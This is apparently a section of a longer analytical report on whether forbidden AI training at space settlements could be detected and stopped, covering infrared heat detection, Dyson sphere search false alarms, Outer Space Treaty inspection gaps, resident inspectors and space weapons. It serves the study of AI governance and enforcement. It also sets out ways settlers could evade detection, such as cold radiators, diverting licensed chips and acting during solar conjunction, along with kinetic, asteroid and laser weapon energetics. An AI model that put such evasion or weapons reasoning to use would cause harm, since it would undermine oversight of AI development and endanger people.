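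Heat can at least set an upper limit on computing. If telescopes show that an object gives off no more than a megawatt, it cannot be running 100,000 H100s. This would let a regime rule out large projects across much of the inner solar system without anyone's consent, if officials knew roughly how efficient the settlers' chips were.

### Telling a computer from a rock

A warm point of light seen by a telescope could be an asteroid rather than a computer. Asteroids near Earth are usually at 200 to 300 K, according to Mainzer and colleagues, so temperature alone would not distinguish a computing site at 300 K from an asteroid. *Validation of the Survey Simulator tool for the NEO Surveyor mission* (2023) notes that WISE measured the heat of more than 150,000 asteroids in 2010 alone. Mainzer and colleagues expect NEO Surveyor to find another 200,000 to 300,000 near Earth, some only 10 metres across.

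The most useful test is whether an object gives off more heat than it absorbs from sunlight. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), the report of a NASA workshop on signs of alien technology, treats any technological site as an energy budget, in which sunlight and any energy the site generates leave as waste heat or signals. A rock generates almost no energy of its own, but a site with a nuclear reactor would give off this extra heat. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) lists such "exothermic 'asteroids'" among the things worth looking for in the solar system.

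To apply this test, astronomers need to know how much sunlight the object absorbs, which depends on its size and how dark it is. They can get a good estimate of its size and temperature with infrared telescopes, then work out how much sunlight it reflects from its brightness in visible light. A one-gigawatt computing site with its own reactor on a dark, one-kilometre asteroid near Earth would roughly double the heat the asteroid gives off. If the heat spread evenly over the surface, the temperature would rise from about 280 K to 330 K, and careful observers would probably notice.

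The same site on a 10-kilometre asteroid in the main belt would be much less conspicuous. The asteroid would absorb about 14 gigawatts of sunlight, so the computers would add only 7 per cent to the heat it gives off. NASA requires NEO Surveyor to measure bright objects to that accuracy, and an irregular asteroid's brightness may vary by more than this as it turns.

A solar-powered site would pass the test, since it gives off only as much energy as it absorbs from sunlight. Astronomers would have to recognise it in another way, such as by how far sunlight pushes it off course. In 2020 a telescope in Hawaii found what appeared to be a small asteroid following Earth around the Sun. Sunlight was pushing it more than it would push a solid rock, which suggested something light and hollow. Within about three months astronomers matched its colours to the steel of an old rocket stage and concluded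 that it was one NASA had launched in 1966. Solar panels would also be very light for their size, so the same method should work for them.

Waste heat from hidden computers would be easier to recognise as artificial farther from the Sun, though harder to detect. A natural body at Neptune's distance is about 50 K and gives off practically nothing at 10 micrometres, so few natural explanations would remain if the Webb telescope saw a 300 K glow there. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that wide-field surveys look for artificial objects in the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) counts only a handful of searches for technology within the solar system, including searches of the Moon's surface and of a few points where objects can keep a stable orbit.

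### Planets, panels and cold radiators

From far away, the heat of a planet's surface masks the heat of a site on it. Mars absorbs about 1.6 × 10^16 watts of sunlight and radiates it back into space as heat, about 16 million times the output of the one-gigawatt site. A telescope near Earth that showed the whole planet as one small disc could not detect the heat the site added.

A camera in orbit around Mars could detect a large data centre on the surface by its heat. Radiators at 300 K give off 459 watts per square metre, against an average of about 110 for Martian ground. At that rate, shedding 1 gigawatt would take about 2.2 square kilometres of radiators. NASA's Mars Odyssey spacecraft has taken infrared pictures with pixels 100 metres across, in which radiators of that area would fill more than 200 pixels. They would stand out best at night, when the ground cools far below freezing. But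 the regime would need to have the camera in orbit beforehand, and settlers who wanted to defy Earth might be able to disable it.

Large data centres on Earth already warm their surroundings. Kiplinger describes a planned site in Utah that would draw nine gigawatts if completed and raise local temperatures by a few degrees. Even so, Epoch AI tracks data centre construction through satellite pictures, permits and public documents, which also show who is building and for what purpose. Observers of a settlement on another world would have fewer such records.

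How bright a site looks also depends on the direction it is seen from. A flat panel is brightest face-on, at twice its average brightness if both faces radiate, and almost invisible edge-on. One telescope might therefore underestimate a site's power or miss the site altogether. Telescopes at several widely separated points around the Sun would be much less likely to miss it, because the site must radiate its heat in some direction.

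Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a site can also radiate the same power from a larger, colder surface. Radiating a gigawatt at 100 K would take 176 square kilometres, 81 times the area required at 300 K. The emission would peak at 29 micrometres, and NEO Surveyor would detect almost none of it. But the total energy reaching Earth would be the same, and so large a surface would be expensive to build. Near Earth's orbit it would also need complete shade, because direct sunlight would warm it well above 100 K.

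Better telescopes for these longer wavelengths may come in the 2030s. Spaceflight Now's *NASA announces new space telescope ‘PRIMA’ to launch in 2033* (2026) reports that NASA has moved PRIMA, a far-infrared observatory, into its preliminary design phase. Zackrisson and colleagues say PRIMA could survey about a quarter of the sky and produce sharper images than WISE did.

### Power is not proof

The heat a site gives off shows how much power it uses, but not what its computers are doing. A gigawatt could train a forbidden model, run permitted ones for the whole solar system or make rocket fuel. Americans use an average of roughly 10 kilowatts each, including industry and transport, so a Martian town of 100,000 people who lived similarly would also give off about a gigawatt. As settlements grew, the heat from a large computer would become a smaller share of their total.

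Heat is more informative when a regime knows what to expect. If a mining station had declared 20 megawatts of machinery and telescopes measured 200, officials would have reason to ask questions. If the station had declared a licensed 200-megawatt data centre, its heat would match the declaration whether the engineers were obeying the rules or breaking them, and only inspectors could tell which.

This weakens the argument that a settlement could complete a forbidden project in secret, but does not refute it. A large, new, undeclared site in open space would be hard to hide for long. But the heat from a small site, or from a licensed one whose operators had switched to forbidden work, might never attract attention.

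### The same site around another star

The Alpha Centauri star system is about 4.4 light-years, or 276,000 AU, away. A one-gigawatt site there would appear about 8 × 10^10 times fainter than it would from 1 AU. Its flux at 10 micrometres would be about 10⁻⁷ microjanskys, several million times too faint for Webb to detect in a few hours, even if the sky around it were empty.

The sky around it would not be empty, because the site would sit beside a star. The NASA workshop's report gives a formula for how much waste heat brightens a star's infrared light:

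$$\frac{\Delta F}{F} = \gamma \left( \frac{T_*}{T_{\text{waste}}} \right)^3 - \alpha$$

Here γ is the waste heat as a fraction of the star's total output, α is the fraction of starlight the structure blocks, and the two temperatures are those of the star and the waste heat. A cool surface gives off nearly all its energy in the infrared, whereas a star gives off most of its energy as visible light, so the cubed term is large, about 7,200 for a star at 5,800 K and waste heat at 300 K.

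Even with that help, a one-gigawatt site would make the brighter star of the pair appear only about one part in 10^14 brighter. Zackrisson and colleagues allow for a 2 per cent error in Webb's basic brightness scale. Settlers would need more than a trillion such sites to brighten the star by 2 per cent, and astronomers might still attribute the extra light to natural dust.

### Searches for structures around stars

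Astronomers have looked for much larger projects. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors to capture its energy, and that the collectors would give off waste heat as infrared light. Astronomers call any such structure a Dyson sphere, whether or not it is a solid shell.

The largest search of other galaxies is G-HAT, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used WISE data to look for civilisations capturing most of their galaxy's starlight in about 100,000 galaxies. It concluded that none was turning more than 85 per cent of that starlight into waste heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could exceed 50 per cent, but dust warmed by young stars produces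 the same glow. One of the fifty is Arp 220, a dusty pair of merging galaxies. In a galaxy like the Milky Way, the 85 per cent limit corresponds to roughly 10^28 one-gigawatt sites.

Project Hephaistos, based mainly at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars in the Milky Way. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024, *Project Hephaistos*) began with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They kept the roughly 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, where a Dyson sphere should be brightest.

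They then compared each star with 220,745 computer models, in which a structure dimmed an ordinary star and gave off the captured energy as heat at between 100 and 700 K. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. They used a neural network to remove stars inside glowing clouds of dust, rejected weak signals, and inspected the remaining images by eye. Seven candidates remained, all small, dim red stars.

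Ren, Garrett and Siemion soon offered a more ordinary explanation in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024). They found radio sources close to three of the stars, labelled A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes at their centres often do. The researchers proposed that distant, dusty galaxies lay almost directly behind the stars, and that WISE had blurred the two together. They thought such galaxies could account for all seven candidates.

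Later observations mostly supported this. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) presents sharper radio images of the source near G, which show an active galaxy in the background. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues compared the stars' exact positions with the centres of their infrared light and searched older, deeper images. They found strong evidence of background galaxies for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, marginal evidence for E and F, and no clear sign of one for D. Of three candidates the project had identified since, two showed marginal evidence and one showed none.

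Zackrisson and colleagues then reported Webb's 2025 observations of D and E. In both cases a galaxy appeared about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from the star, far too close for WISE to separate the two. At 15 micrometres, star D supplied only about 2 per cent of the light attributed to it in the WISE data. A Dyson sphere around either star would have been far too small for Webb to see as a separate object, so the extra light could not have come from one.

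Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies in 2024 and judged that they could explain only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues traced part of the error to the choice of sample. Suazo's team had calculated the chance of a coincidence only for stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths, but some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added light. Across all five million stars, the same chance would give about six galaxies within one arcsecond of a star. Zackrisson's team considers this figure unrealistic too, because other steps in the search would have removed some of those cases.

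A search for forbidden computers would have the same problem, because a search through millions of objects for something rare will mostly find unusual coincidences. Seven false alarms among five million stars is a very low rate, and the same rate among a million asteroids would produce only one or two. But a real violation would look much like a false alarm at first, and archive data can make a coincidence look convincing, as happened with D. Webb observations settled the question for D and E more than a year after Suazo and colleagues published their list. Astronomers could check a suspect within the solar system much faster, since it would be far brighter and nearby spacecraft might be able to take a closer look.

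### How large a project these searches could find

Suazo and colleagues considered only structures that captured at least a tenth of a star's light. A tenth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10^25 watts, enough to power 4 × 10^16 one-gigawatt data centres. For the dimmer red dwarfs on the list, a tenth would power about 10^15. A search like Project Hephaistos can therefore find only projects at least 10^15 to 10^16 times larger than today's largest data centre, depending on the star.

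An industry that began with one gigawatt and doubled its power every year would need about 53 years to grow that large. A colony at Alpha Centauri could finish a forbidden AI decades before then. The first evidence would take another 4.4 years to reach Earth, where astronomers would still have to rule out a dusty galaxy behind the star as the source.

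## Who could inspect and decide when Earth is slow to answer

If a site's heat did not match what its owners had declared, somebody would have to go inside to find out why. That person would need a legal right to enter and a way to check what the computers were doing.

Computers are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and often find traces of them by swabbing surfaces. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather, and an operator can copy the finished model and delete the original in minutes.

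After counting the chips, inspectors would have to check the operators' logs against the work the chips were really doing. They could pick a chip at random, save its latest piece of work and rerun it on a machine they trusted. If the results differed, the log would be false.

Suppose engineers at a licensed site with 100,000 H100 chips secretly diverted 1 per cent of them. Those 1,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Each random check would have a 1 per cent chance of landing on a diverted chip, so inspectors would need about 300 checks in those 12 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Monitoring equipment could do the required 25 checks a day, but an official who visited once a year would almost certainly miss the project. The 95 per cent figure also assumes that a check always exposes a false log, and the operators would try to prevent that.

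### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on who may enter a site in space. Under Article VI, each government is responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space and must give private activities "authorization and continuing supervision". The American government would therefore have to supervise an American company's data centre on Mars.

In practice, supervision is patchy. The US Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, but says it does not generally supervise crewed missions in between, because Congress has restricted its role. The terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, ask customers to "recognize Mars as a free planet" where no government on Earth has authority. A company's contract cannot cancel a treaty between governments, but this one suggests what a likely founder of a Martian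 settlement would prefer.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew. If engineers at an American-registered station broke a rule on AI, American officials could arrest them, but Chinese officials could not. A company might avoid the rules by registering its station in a country that had not agreed to them, much as shipowners register ships in countries with looser regulations.

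How the article applies also becomes less clear as a settlement grows. It grants jurisdiction over objects launched into space, and mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body" only in the sentence about ownership. Lawyers could dispute whether that jurisdiction covers a data centre that settlers built from Martian metal and filled with chips made on Mars.

Article XII comes closest to a right of inspection. Stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies must be open to representatives of other member countries "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give "reasonable advance notice", so that both sides can consult, keep everyone safe and avoid disrupting the facility's work.

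Lawyers disagree about whether a host could use the notice rule to keep visitors out. Nelson and Schuman (2026), in *Return to the Moon*, read the treaty article as letting the country that installs a station control access to it. The drafting history somewhat supports the opposite reading. According to Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, the United States first proposed access "at all times", copying the treaty that governs Antarctica. The Soviet Union wanted the two sides to agree on the time of each visit. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, objected that the Soviet proposal would frustrate the right of access.

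The final text left out "at all times" and added the notice rule, and Goldberg told the US Senate that notice did not give the host a veto. He also took "reciprocity" to mean that a country could refuse visitors only from a country that had refused its visitors. Other delegates had feared the word would mean that a country without a station had no right to visit anyone else's. Goldberg's reading was the American one, and no government has yet had to test it on another world. The first test may come on the Moon. McGill University's *After Artemis II* suggests that tensions between the treaty's articles could become real around Artemis IV and V, American missions that may leave lasting equipment there.

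A host could do a lot of damage by delaying an inspection without refusing it outright. Nobody on Earth could easily disprove a claim that a dust storm or a faulty airlock made a visit unsafe. Three months of such excuses would give the fastest kind of project enough time to finish.

### Where the treaty runs out

Article XII applies only to things on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it would not cover a data centre floating in space. According to Dembling and Arons, an Indian delegate suggested adding outer space to the article because he thought countries would one day build platforms there, but the other delegates apparently did not take the idea seriously. As a result, foreign officials may ask to visit a base on an asteroid but have no right to enter a station drifting a kilometre away from it, even though floating stations are the sites telescopes could find most easily.

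The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have closed much of this gap, since it also covers orbits around celestial bodies and does not make visits depend on reciprocity. But only a handful of countries ratified it, none of them a spacefaring power (Sandler 2025, *Governing Outer Space*).

The Outer Space Treaty also contains no rule against training an AI system. Article IV bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from other worlds, but the treaty does not define them, and few governments would accept that a training run was a weapon. Under Article IX, a government that expects another's activity to interfere harmfully with its own may request a consultation but cannot demand an inspection. Article XII allows visits to facilities on other worlds but does not mention any right to read logs, copy files or remove a chip for testing.

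Goldberg saw little need for stronger rules. He told senators that for the foreseeable future it would be "immensely difficult" to do anything forbidden on the Moon undetected. That was reasonable when the main worry was military bases, but a thousand chips would fit in a small building, which could be harder to detect.

A government could also leave the treaty. Withdrawal takes effect one year after written notice, so a government that gave notice just after a launch window closed would be free of the treaty almost two years before inspectors from Earth could land on Mars.

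Sandler thinks that amending the treaty is politically unrealistic because its more than 110 members have conflicting interests, and that no spacefaring country would accept supervision by an international body. The paper instead proposes regular conferences where members would agree on what the existing words mean. Such a conference might decide that "continuing supervision" includes counting AI chips, but it could hardly decide that a free-flying station is on a celestial body. Limits on AI development would therefore need their own treaty, and rival powers would probably have to inspect each other's sites directly, as American and Chinese inspectors would under MIRI's draft.

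### How nuclear inspectors get in

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the agency's 1965 rules, which tie the number of inspections to the amount of nuclear material. That amount is measured in "effective kilograms", which count plutonium by weight and discount uranium according to its enrichment. A reactor with one effective kilogram or less gets no routine inspections, and one with ten gets at most two a year. Above 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times, without notice if surprise is necessary. A treaty on AI could similarly tie the number of inspections to the number of chips at a site.

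The IAEA also estimates how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts if the factories were ready. It uses these estimates, 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, to decide how soon inspectors must be able to detect a theft. By the same reasoning, inspectors would have to check a site with 1,000 AI chips more often than every 12 days, and would have to live at a much larger one.

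Short notice became more important after 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a place that the government has not declared, and at least two hours' notice for some inspections of declared facilities. In exceptional circumstances they may give less. The IAEA counted 141 states with the protocol in force in March 2023.

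Even with access, inspectors may not get answers quickly. In September 2005, after two and a half years of intensive inspections in Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it still could not settle some important questions about the country's nuclear work.

Inspectors travelling from Earth could not surprise settlers on Mars. On a minimum-energy route, their launch would give the settlers more than eight months' warning, enough time to delete a model and move the chips. Only inspectors who already lived on Mars could inspect at two hours' or 24 hours' notice.

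### Deciding from Earth or on the spot

After inspectors reported a violation, officials on Earth could make every decision about the response themselves and accept the delay, or they could delegate some of their authority to people or machines at the settlement.

The Space Review's essay on governing with communication delays argues that "jurisdiction begins to decay with distance" when events can move faster than a reply from Earth. Each settlement would need some authority of its own because people there could not wait for instructions in an emergency. According to the essay, law in space would work largely through equipment and services. Sensor readings might serve as testimony, insurers might refuse to cover an unsafe station, and officials might impose an embargo by letting access keys expire.

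Expiring keys would suit AI chips well. If a chip needed a new licence from Earth every day, officials could stop it by sending nothing, and settlers couldn't keep it running by jamming the signal. But a solar storm or a broken antenna could also stop the chip. The essay raises the question of who would audit such systems, and who would hear an appeal when the data were late or corrupted. If the same computers controlled a habitat's air supply, a mistaken shutdown could kill people, so engineers would have to run life support on separate computers.

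The essay reasons by analogy, for example to the G7 countries' use of shipping insurance to limit the price of Russian oil. That kind of pressure works on people who still need to trade, and a self-sufficient settlement might not need to.

Two legal scholars who study how governments manage risk reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They argue that distance could make it costly or impossible to monitor settlements from Earth or send police to them. The threat of punishment would also be a poor deterrent, since the worst disasters could destroy the courts. Residents might resist rules made on a planet they no longer felt attached to. The scholars suggest that settlements may need their own courts, police and perhaps lawmakers, aided by advanced surveillance technology, possibly including AI. They favor adding institutions gradually and revising them with experience, but accept that trial and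 error is a bad method when a single error could be impossible to recover from.

Their two detailed examples are asteroid defence and the spread of microbes between planets, so applying their argument to AI is an extrapolation. But one example shows what can go wrong when people on the spot use their own judgement. When Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in 1969, NASA had arranged a quarantine in case the astronauts brought back dangerous microbes. The capsule was hot and the sea was rough, so the recovery team opened the hatch and let the air out. The scholars think the team put the well-being of three famous men ahead of preventing a very unlikely catastrophe. Inspectors who had lived among settlers for years would also be tempted to put the people around them first.

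### Delegates who change sides

An inspector might take a bribe, fear losing friends, or come to believe that the settlers were right. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, concerns the same problem on a larger scale. It compares today's space companies with the European East India Companies, to which governments delegated power overseas.

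The British East India Company's rule in Bengal is a well-documented case. In the late eighteenth century a letter from London took roughly five to eight months by ship, and an answer could take two years. Many of the Company's employees became rich through private trade and gifts from local rulers. In 1773 Parliament tried to control them by making Warren Hastings governor-general, paying him £25,000 a year, banning gifts, and giving him a council of four who could outvote him.

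Three of the councillors, who had come from Britain, opposed Hastings and usually won for nearly two years. One of them, George Monson, died in September 1776, and Hastings took control with his casting vote. The next councillor from Britain reached Calcutta 15 months later, by which time a second of the three had died. The House of Commons impeached Hastings after he came home. His trial lasted seven years and ended in acquittal in 1795.

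Hastings's rivals on the council in Calcutta restrained him far better than letters from London could. But that check depended on a few people whom nobody could replace quickly, and a system that relied on inspectors on Mars would have the same weakness.

Other parts of the comparison do not hold. Officials on Earth could exchange messages with Mars within an hour, so an inspector could not claim to be waiting for orders, and each member of a team could report separately. Hastings governed millions of people and had an army, whereas inspectors might be a handful of guests who relied on their hosts for air. Most Company officials hoped to retire in Britain, where Parliament could hold them to account, but people who had settled on Mars might never return to Earth. Parliament could recall a bad governor and repair some of the harm, which would not be possible with a superintelligence.

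### A suspected violation on Mars

Suppose a camera orbiting Mars finds that a declared mining station is giving off ten times the expected heat. The timeline below assumes that, without inspectors on Mars, officials spend two weeks checking the pictures and three more questioning the station and deciding to send a team. If inspectors already live on Mars, they need a day to study the alarm, then give 24 hours' notice and travel for a day. In either case, the inspection takes a week, and governments take another to decide what to do.

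| Step | No inspectors on Mars | Inspectors already on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Camera records the extra heat | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Officials order an inspection | Day 35 | Day 1 |
| Inspectors enter the station | Day 294 to day 1,074 | Day 3 |
| Inspectors send their findings to Earth | Day 301 to day 1,081 | Day 10 |
| Governments decide what to do | Day 308 to day 1,088 | Day 17 |

The ranges in the middle column depend on the launch window. Even the earliest decision would come too late to stop a three-month project, and the latest would come too late for a two-year one. With inspectors on Mars, governments could reach a decision well before either project was complete, but they would still need a way to carry it out.

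The radio delay between Earth and Mars hardly matters here. Letting the inspectors make the final decision would save the week that governments would take, but a committee on Earth with standing authority to act could save most of that time too. The strongest reason to let inspectors on Mars decide is that contact with Earth sometimes fails. About every 26 months the Sun comes between the two planets, and NASA stops sending commands to its spacecraft at Mars for roughly two weeks. Settlers could plan a violation for those weeks. Relay satellites elsewhere around the Sun could keep the link open, but without them inspectors would need emergency powers.

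Even 17 days would be too long for a large data centre, which could exceed the treaty's limit within hours. Equipment at such a site would have to pause the chips automatically whenever someone blocked an inspector or disabled a sensor, and officials could restart them after hearing an explanation. A false alarm would lose the settlers some computing time. Near Neptune, replies from Earth would take much longer, so the equipment or the people there would have to handle more of these cases alone.

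### What could replace a force from Earth

To replace a force from Earth, resident inspectors would need the right to enter every site, including stations in orbit, and their own vehicles to reach them. They would need their own sensors and radio, so that settlers could not silence them without alarming Earth. They would also need enough air, food and power for 34 months, the longest they might wait for help.

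Finally, the inspectors would need the power to stop a project, either by controlling the chips or by force. Controlling the chips' licences might be enough until the settlement could make its own chips. A garrison would raise a legal problem, because Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids military bases and fortifications on other worlds, though it allows military personnel to do peaceful work. Inspectors with enough weapons to overpower a settlement would be close to governing it, and Earth would have to worry about their ambitions as well as the settlers'.

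Replacing inspectors regularly would make them less likely to become attached to their hosts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at nuclear power stations and normally moves them after at most seven years. The same limit would work on Mars, where a new team could arrive after each launch window, but it would be difficult at Jupiter. Neptune is decades away by the minimum-energy route, so unless ships become much faster, inspectors sent there would have to stay permanently.

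Several inspectors who reported separately would be harder to corrupt than one. If each of five independently had a 10 per cent chance of hiding a violation, all five would hide it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the settlers threatened to cut off everyone's air, all five might give in together. Teams from rival governments, with separate supplies and radio links, would be more independent. One inspector's report should be enough to start an investigation, but shutting down a settlement's computers should require several to agree, since any one of them might be mistaken or malicious.

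Years of clean reports would be weak evidence of loyalty, because corrupt inspectors would send the same reports as honest ones who had found nothing. Officials could learn more by secretly planting violations, such as undeclared chips or a false log. If inspectors reported all of 59 planted violations, officials could be 95 per cent confident that they would report at least 95 per cent of similar ones. The tests would not show how inspectors would act in a real rebellion, because those who had joined it might recognise the planted violations, report them all and hide only the real one.

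Officials would therefore also need evidence that the inspectors could not control, such as heat measurements from orbit and records of every chip shipped from Earth. A team whose reports kept matching this evidence would earn some trust. It would earn more by reporting violations that the evidence could not have revealed, especially those by its own government.

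## Attack, defence and deterrence among settlements

Inspectors who found a forbidden project but could not switch off its chips would need force, or a believable threat of it. A weapon might arrive late or miss, and settlers who expected an attack might strike first.

### Speed as a weapon

Weapons in space do not need explosives. A moving object carries energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2} m v^2$$

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. An object of 100 tonnes moving at 30 kilometres a second, about the speed at which Earth circles the Sun, carries 4.5 × 10^13 joules, the energy of about 11 kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13. Because energy grows with the square of speed, an object at 3 kilometres a second carries roughly its own mass in TNT, and one at 30 carries about a hundred times its mass.

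Missiles from Earth would usually be slower than that. On a minimum-energy route, a 100-tonne missile would hit Mars at about 5.7 kilometres a second, releasing as much energy as 390 tonnes of TNT. That would wreck a large building but not a city. The same missile sent from Mars would reach Earth at about 11.6 kilometres a second, with four times the energy, because Earth's gravity is stronger.

The fast ships that might bring police in time would be far more destructive. A 100-tonne ship that accelerated at 0.01 g all the way to Mars would arrive in 25 days at 210 kilometres a second, with kinetic energy equal to half a megaton of TNT. If somebody built an engine capable of this, any patrol ship that used it could also be used as a weapon. A ship carrying inspectors would start braking halfway, after about 17 days. Until then settlers could not tell it from a missile, and if it never braked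 they would have about a week to react.

### Diverted asteroids

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned that any technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. They had in mind a series of nuclear explosions beside the asteroid, each nudging it slightly. They thought aiming an asteroid at Earth would be harder than deflecting one, but not ten or a hundred times harder.

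For example, they and two colleagues calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put an asteroid called 1991 OA on course to hit Earth in 2070. Scaling their figures for larger impacts suggests that an asteroid one kilometre across would release roughly 30,000 megatons, 500 times the energy of the bombs that diverted it. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids that size crossing Earth's orbit, and only about one a century would pass close enough to use. The two thought that an attacker with a full catalogue might need to wait only a few years.

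Sagan and Ostro supported the catalogue, but wanted governments to put off building deflection systems until someone found an asteroid that was going to hit. They expected decades of warning. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan put the chance of needing a deflection system in any 50 years at about 1 in 10,000, and thought the chance of misuse was almost certainly larger, though he had no way to measure it.

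*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSBs are small solar system bodies, such as asteroids and comets), an analysis from the charity Founders Pledge, argues that asteroids make clumsy weapons. Hitting one small target with an asteroid is harder than making it miss, which is all a defender has to do. The analysis quotes a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that an attacker could routinely find suitable asteroids within a month or two, with effects ranging from tens of kilotons to many megatons. But months would pass between the decision and the impact, and by then the conflict might have changed completely.

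The defender's advantage depends on how much warning there is. Deflecting an asteroid by one Earth radius means changing its velocity by about 2 centimetres a second if it is ten years from impact, but by about 80 if it is three months away. Sagan and Ostro said that a single push that changed the velocity by much more than a metre a second would break the asteroid up. Defenders should therefore win easily with years of warning, but might not with only a few months.

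Settlers are more likely than enforcers to find asteroids useful as weapons. An asteroid would be too slow, inaccurate and destructive for any sensible enforcer to use against a data centre. Settlers would live closer to the asteroids, might already move them for mining, and would have a large target in Earth. Deudney makes this argument about settlers in *Dark Skies*. The Founders Pledge analysis largely accepts it but argues that such weapons are still unlikely, because a society able to build them could build better ones.

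### Lasers and distance

The better weapon in that analysis is a directed-energy weapon such as a laser, which strikes at the speed of light and can fire again. But a laser beam spreads. Even with a perfect mirror, the spot it makes has a width of about

$$w = 2.44 \, \frac{\lambda d}{D}$$

where λ is the wavelength, *d* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. The table assumes a one-gigawatt infrared laser with a wavelength of one micrometre and a mirror 10 metres across, and compares the light in the spot with sunlight near Earth.

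| Distance to target | Width of the spot | Strength compared with sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 24 cm | 16 million times |
| Earth to Moon | 94 m | About 100 times |
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 14 km | About 1/200 |
| Earth to Mars at 1.5 AU | 55 km | About 1/3,000 |

This laser could cut up a satellite from 1,000 kilometres away and might damage equipment on the Moon, but it would have no noticeable effect on Mars. To do as much damage at 1.5 AU as at the Moon, it would need either a mirror nearly 6 kilometres wide or 340,000 gigawatts of power, about a hundred times the world's present electricity output.

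Targets can evade such weapons except at short range, although *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* calls them impossible to evade. A gunner on Earth would see a target at 1.5 AU as it was 12 minutes earlier, and the beam would take another 12 minutes to arrive. Over the combined delay, a floating station could move out of a 100-metre spot by accelerating at less than a hundred-thousandth of g. A building on Mars cannot dodge, but a few metres of soil would protect anything underneath.

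Lasers might cover these distances if somebody built industry on the scale of a Dyson swarm. In the model behind *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, whoever starts such a swarm first has about five times as much energy as the runner-up after about 36 years, and could use it to destroy the runner-up with lasers or missiles. Either an enforcer or a settlement with that lead could burn a data centre on Mars.

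### The argument over who has the advantage

Military writers disagree about whether space favours attackers, and nearly all their evidence comes from satellites around Earth.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025), an article in the journal *Space and Defense*, argues that attackers have the advantage in space. On Earth, defenders benefit from nearby supplies, places to hide and fortified positions. Kleitz argues that the openness and remoteness of space remove these benefits, so the side that seizes the initiative tends to win, and a defender's best response is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz accepts that this gives each side a reason to strike first, but thinks deterrence and arms control could still keep the peace.

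In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman (2024), a US Space Force officer, compares the cost of a satellite with the cost of disabling one. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million shooting down one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. New GPS navigation satellites cost about $497 million each, while in one experiment a $420 radio stopped a drone from using GPS at close range. Goodman also argues that better tracking helps attackers because it leaves satellites unable to hide.

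In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020), Townsend, a US Army officer, argues that it is mistaken and dangerous to believe that attackers have the advantage in space. Townsend agrees that an attacker can easily destroy a single satellite, which follows a predictable path and cannot carry much armour. But armies need the information satellites provide, and if an attacker disables one satellite, a competent defender can switch to another within moments. Townsend concludes that attackers have a strong advantage against a single satellite, but that the balance is roughly even against a whole constellation. A country trying to keep some use of space has a slight advantage over anyone trying to deny it.

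Launches since then have strengthened that argument, raising the number of active satellites from the 2,218 that Townsend counted in December 2019 to about 15,800 by May 2026. The two officers also address different questions, since Goodman gives prices for destroying one machine and Townsend asks whether destroying it achieves anything.

The same distinction applies to a forbidden AI project. An unfinished project with all its chips in one building is like a single satellite, because one good hit would end it. A finished model is like a constellation, because its owners can store copies in many places and run them wherever there are spare chips. An attack is therefore much more effective before training ends than afterwards.

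Both officers recommend more defence. Townsend wants countries to spread their satellites out and protect them, because defensive preparations frighten rivals less than weapons do. A peaceful settlement that followed this advice would bury its buildings, scatter its factories and keep interceptors ready. These defences would make it much harder to police, even if it had never thought of building a forbidden AI.

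### What changes between planets

Goodman also reports the standard theory that long distances, rough ground and places to hide all favour defenders. Mars has all three, while low Earth orbit has little of any of them.

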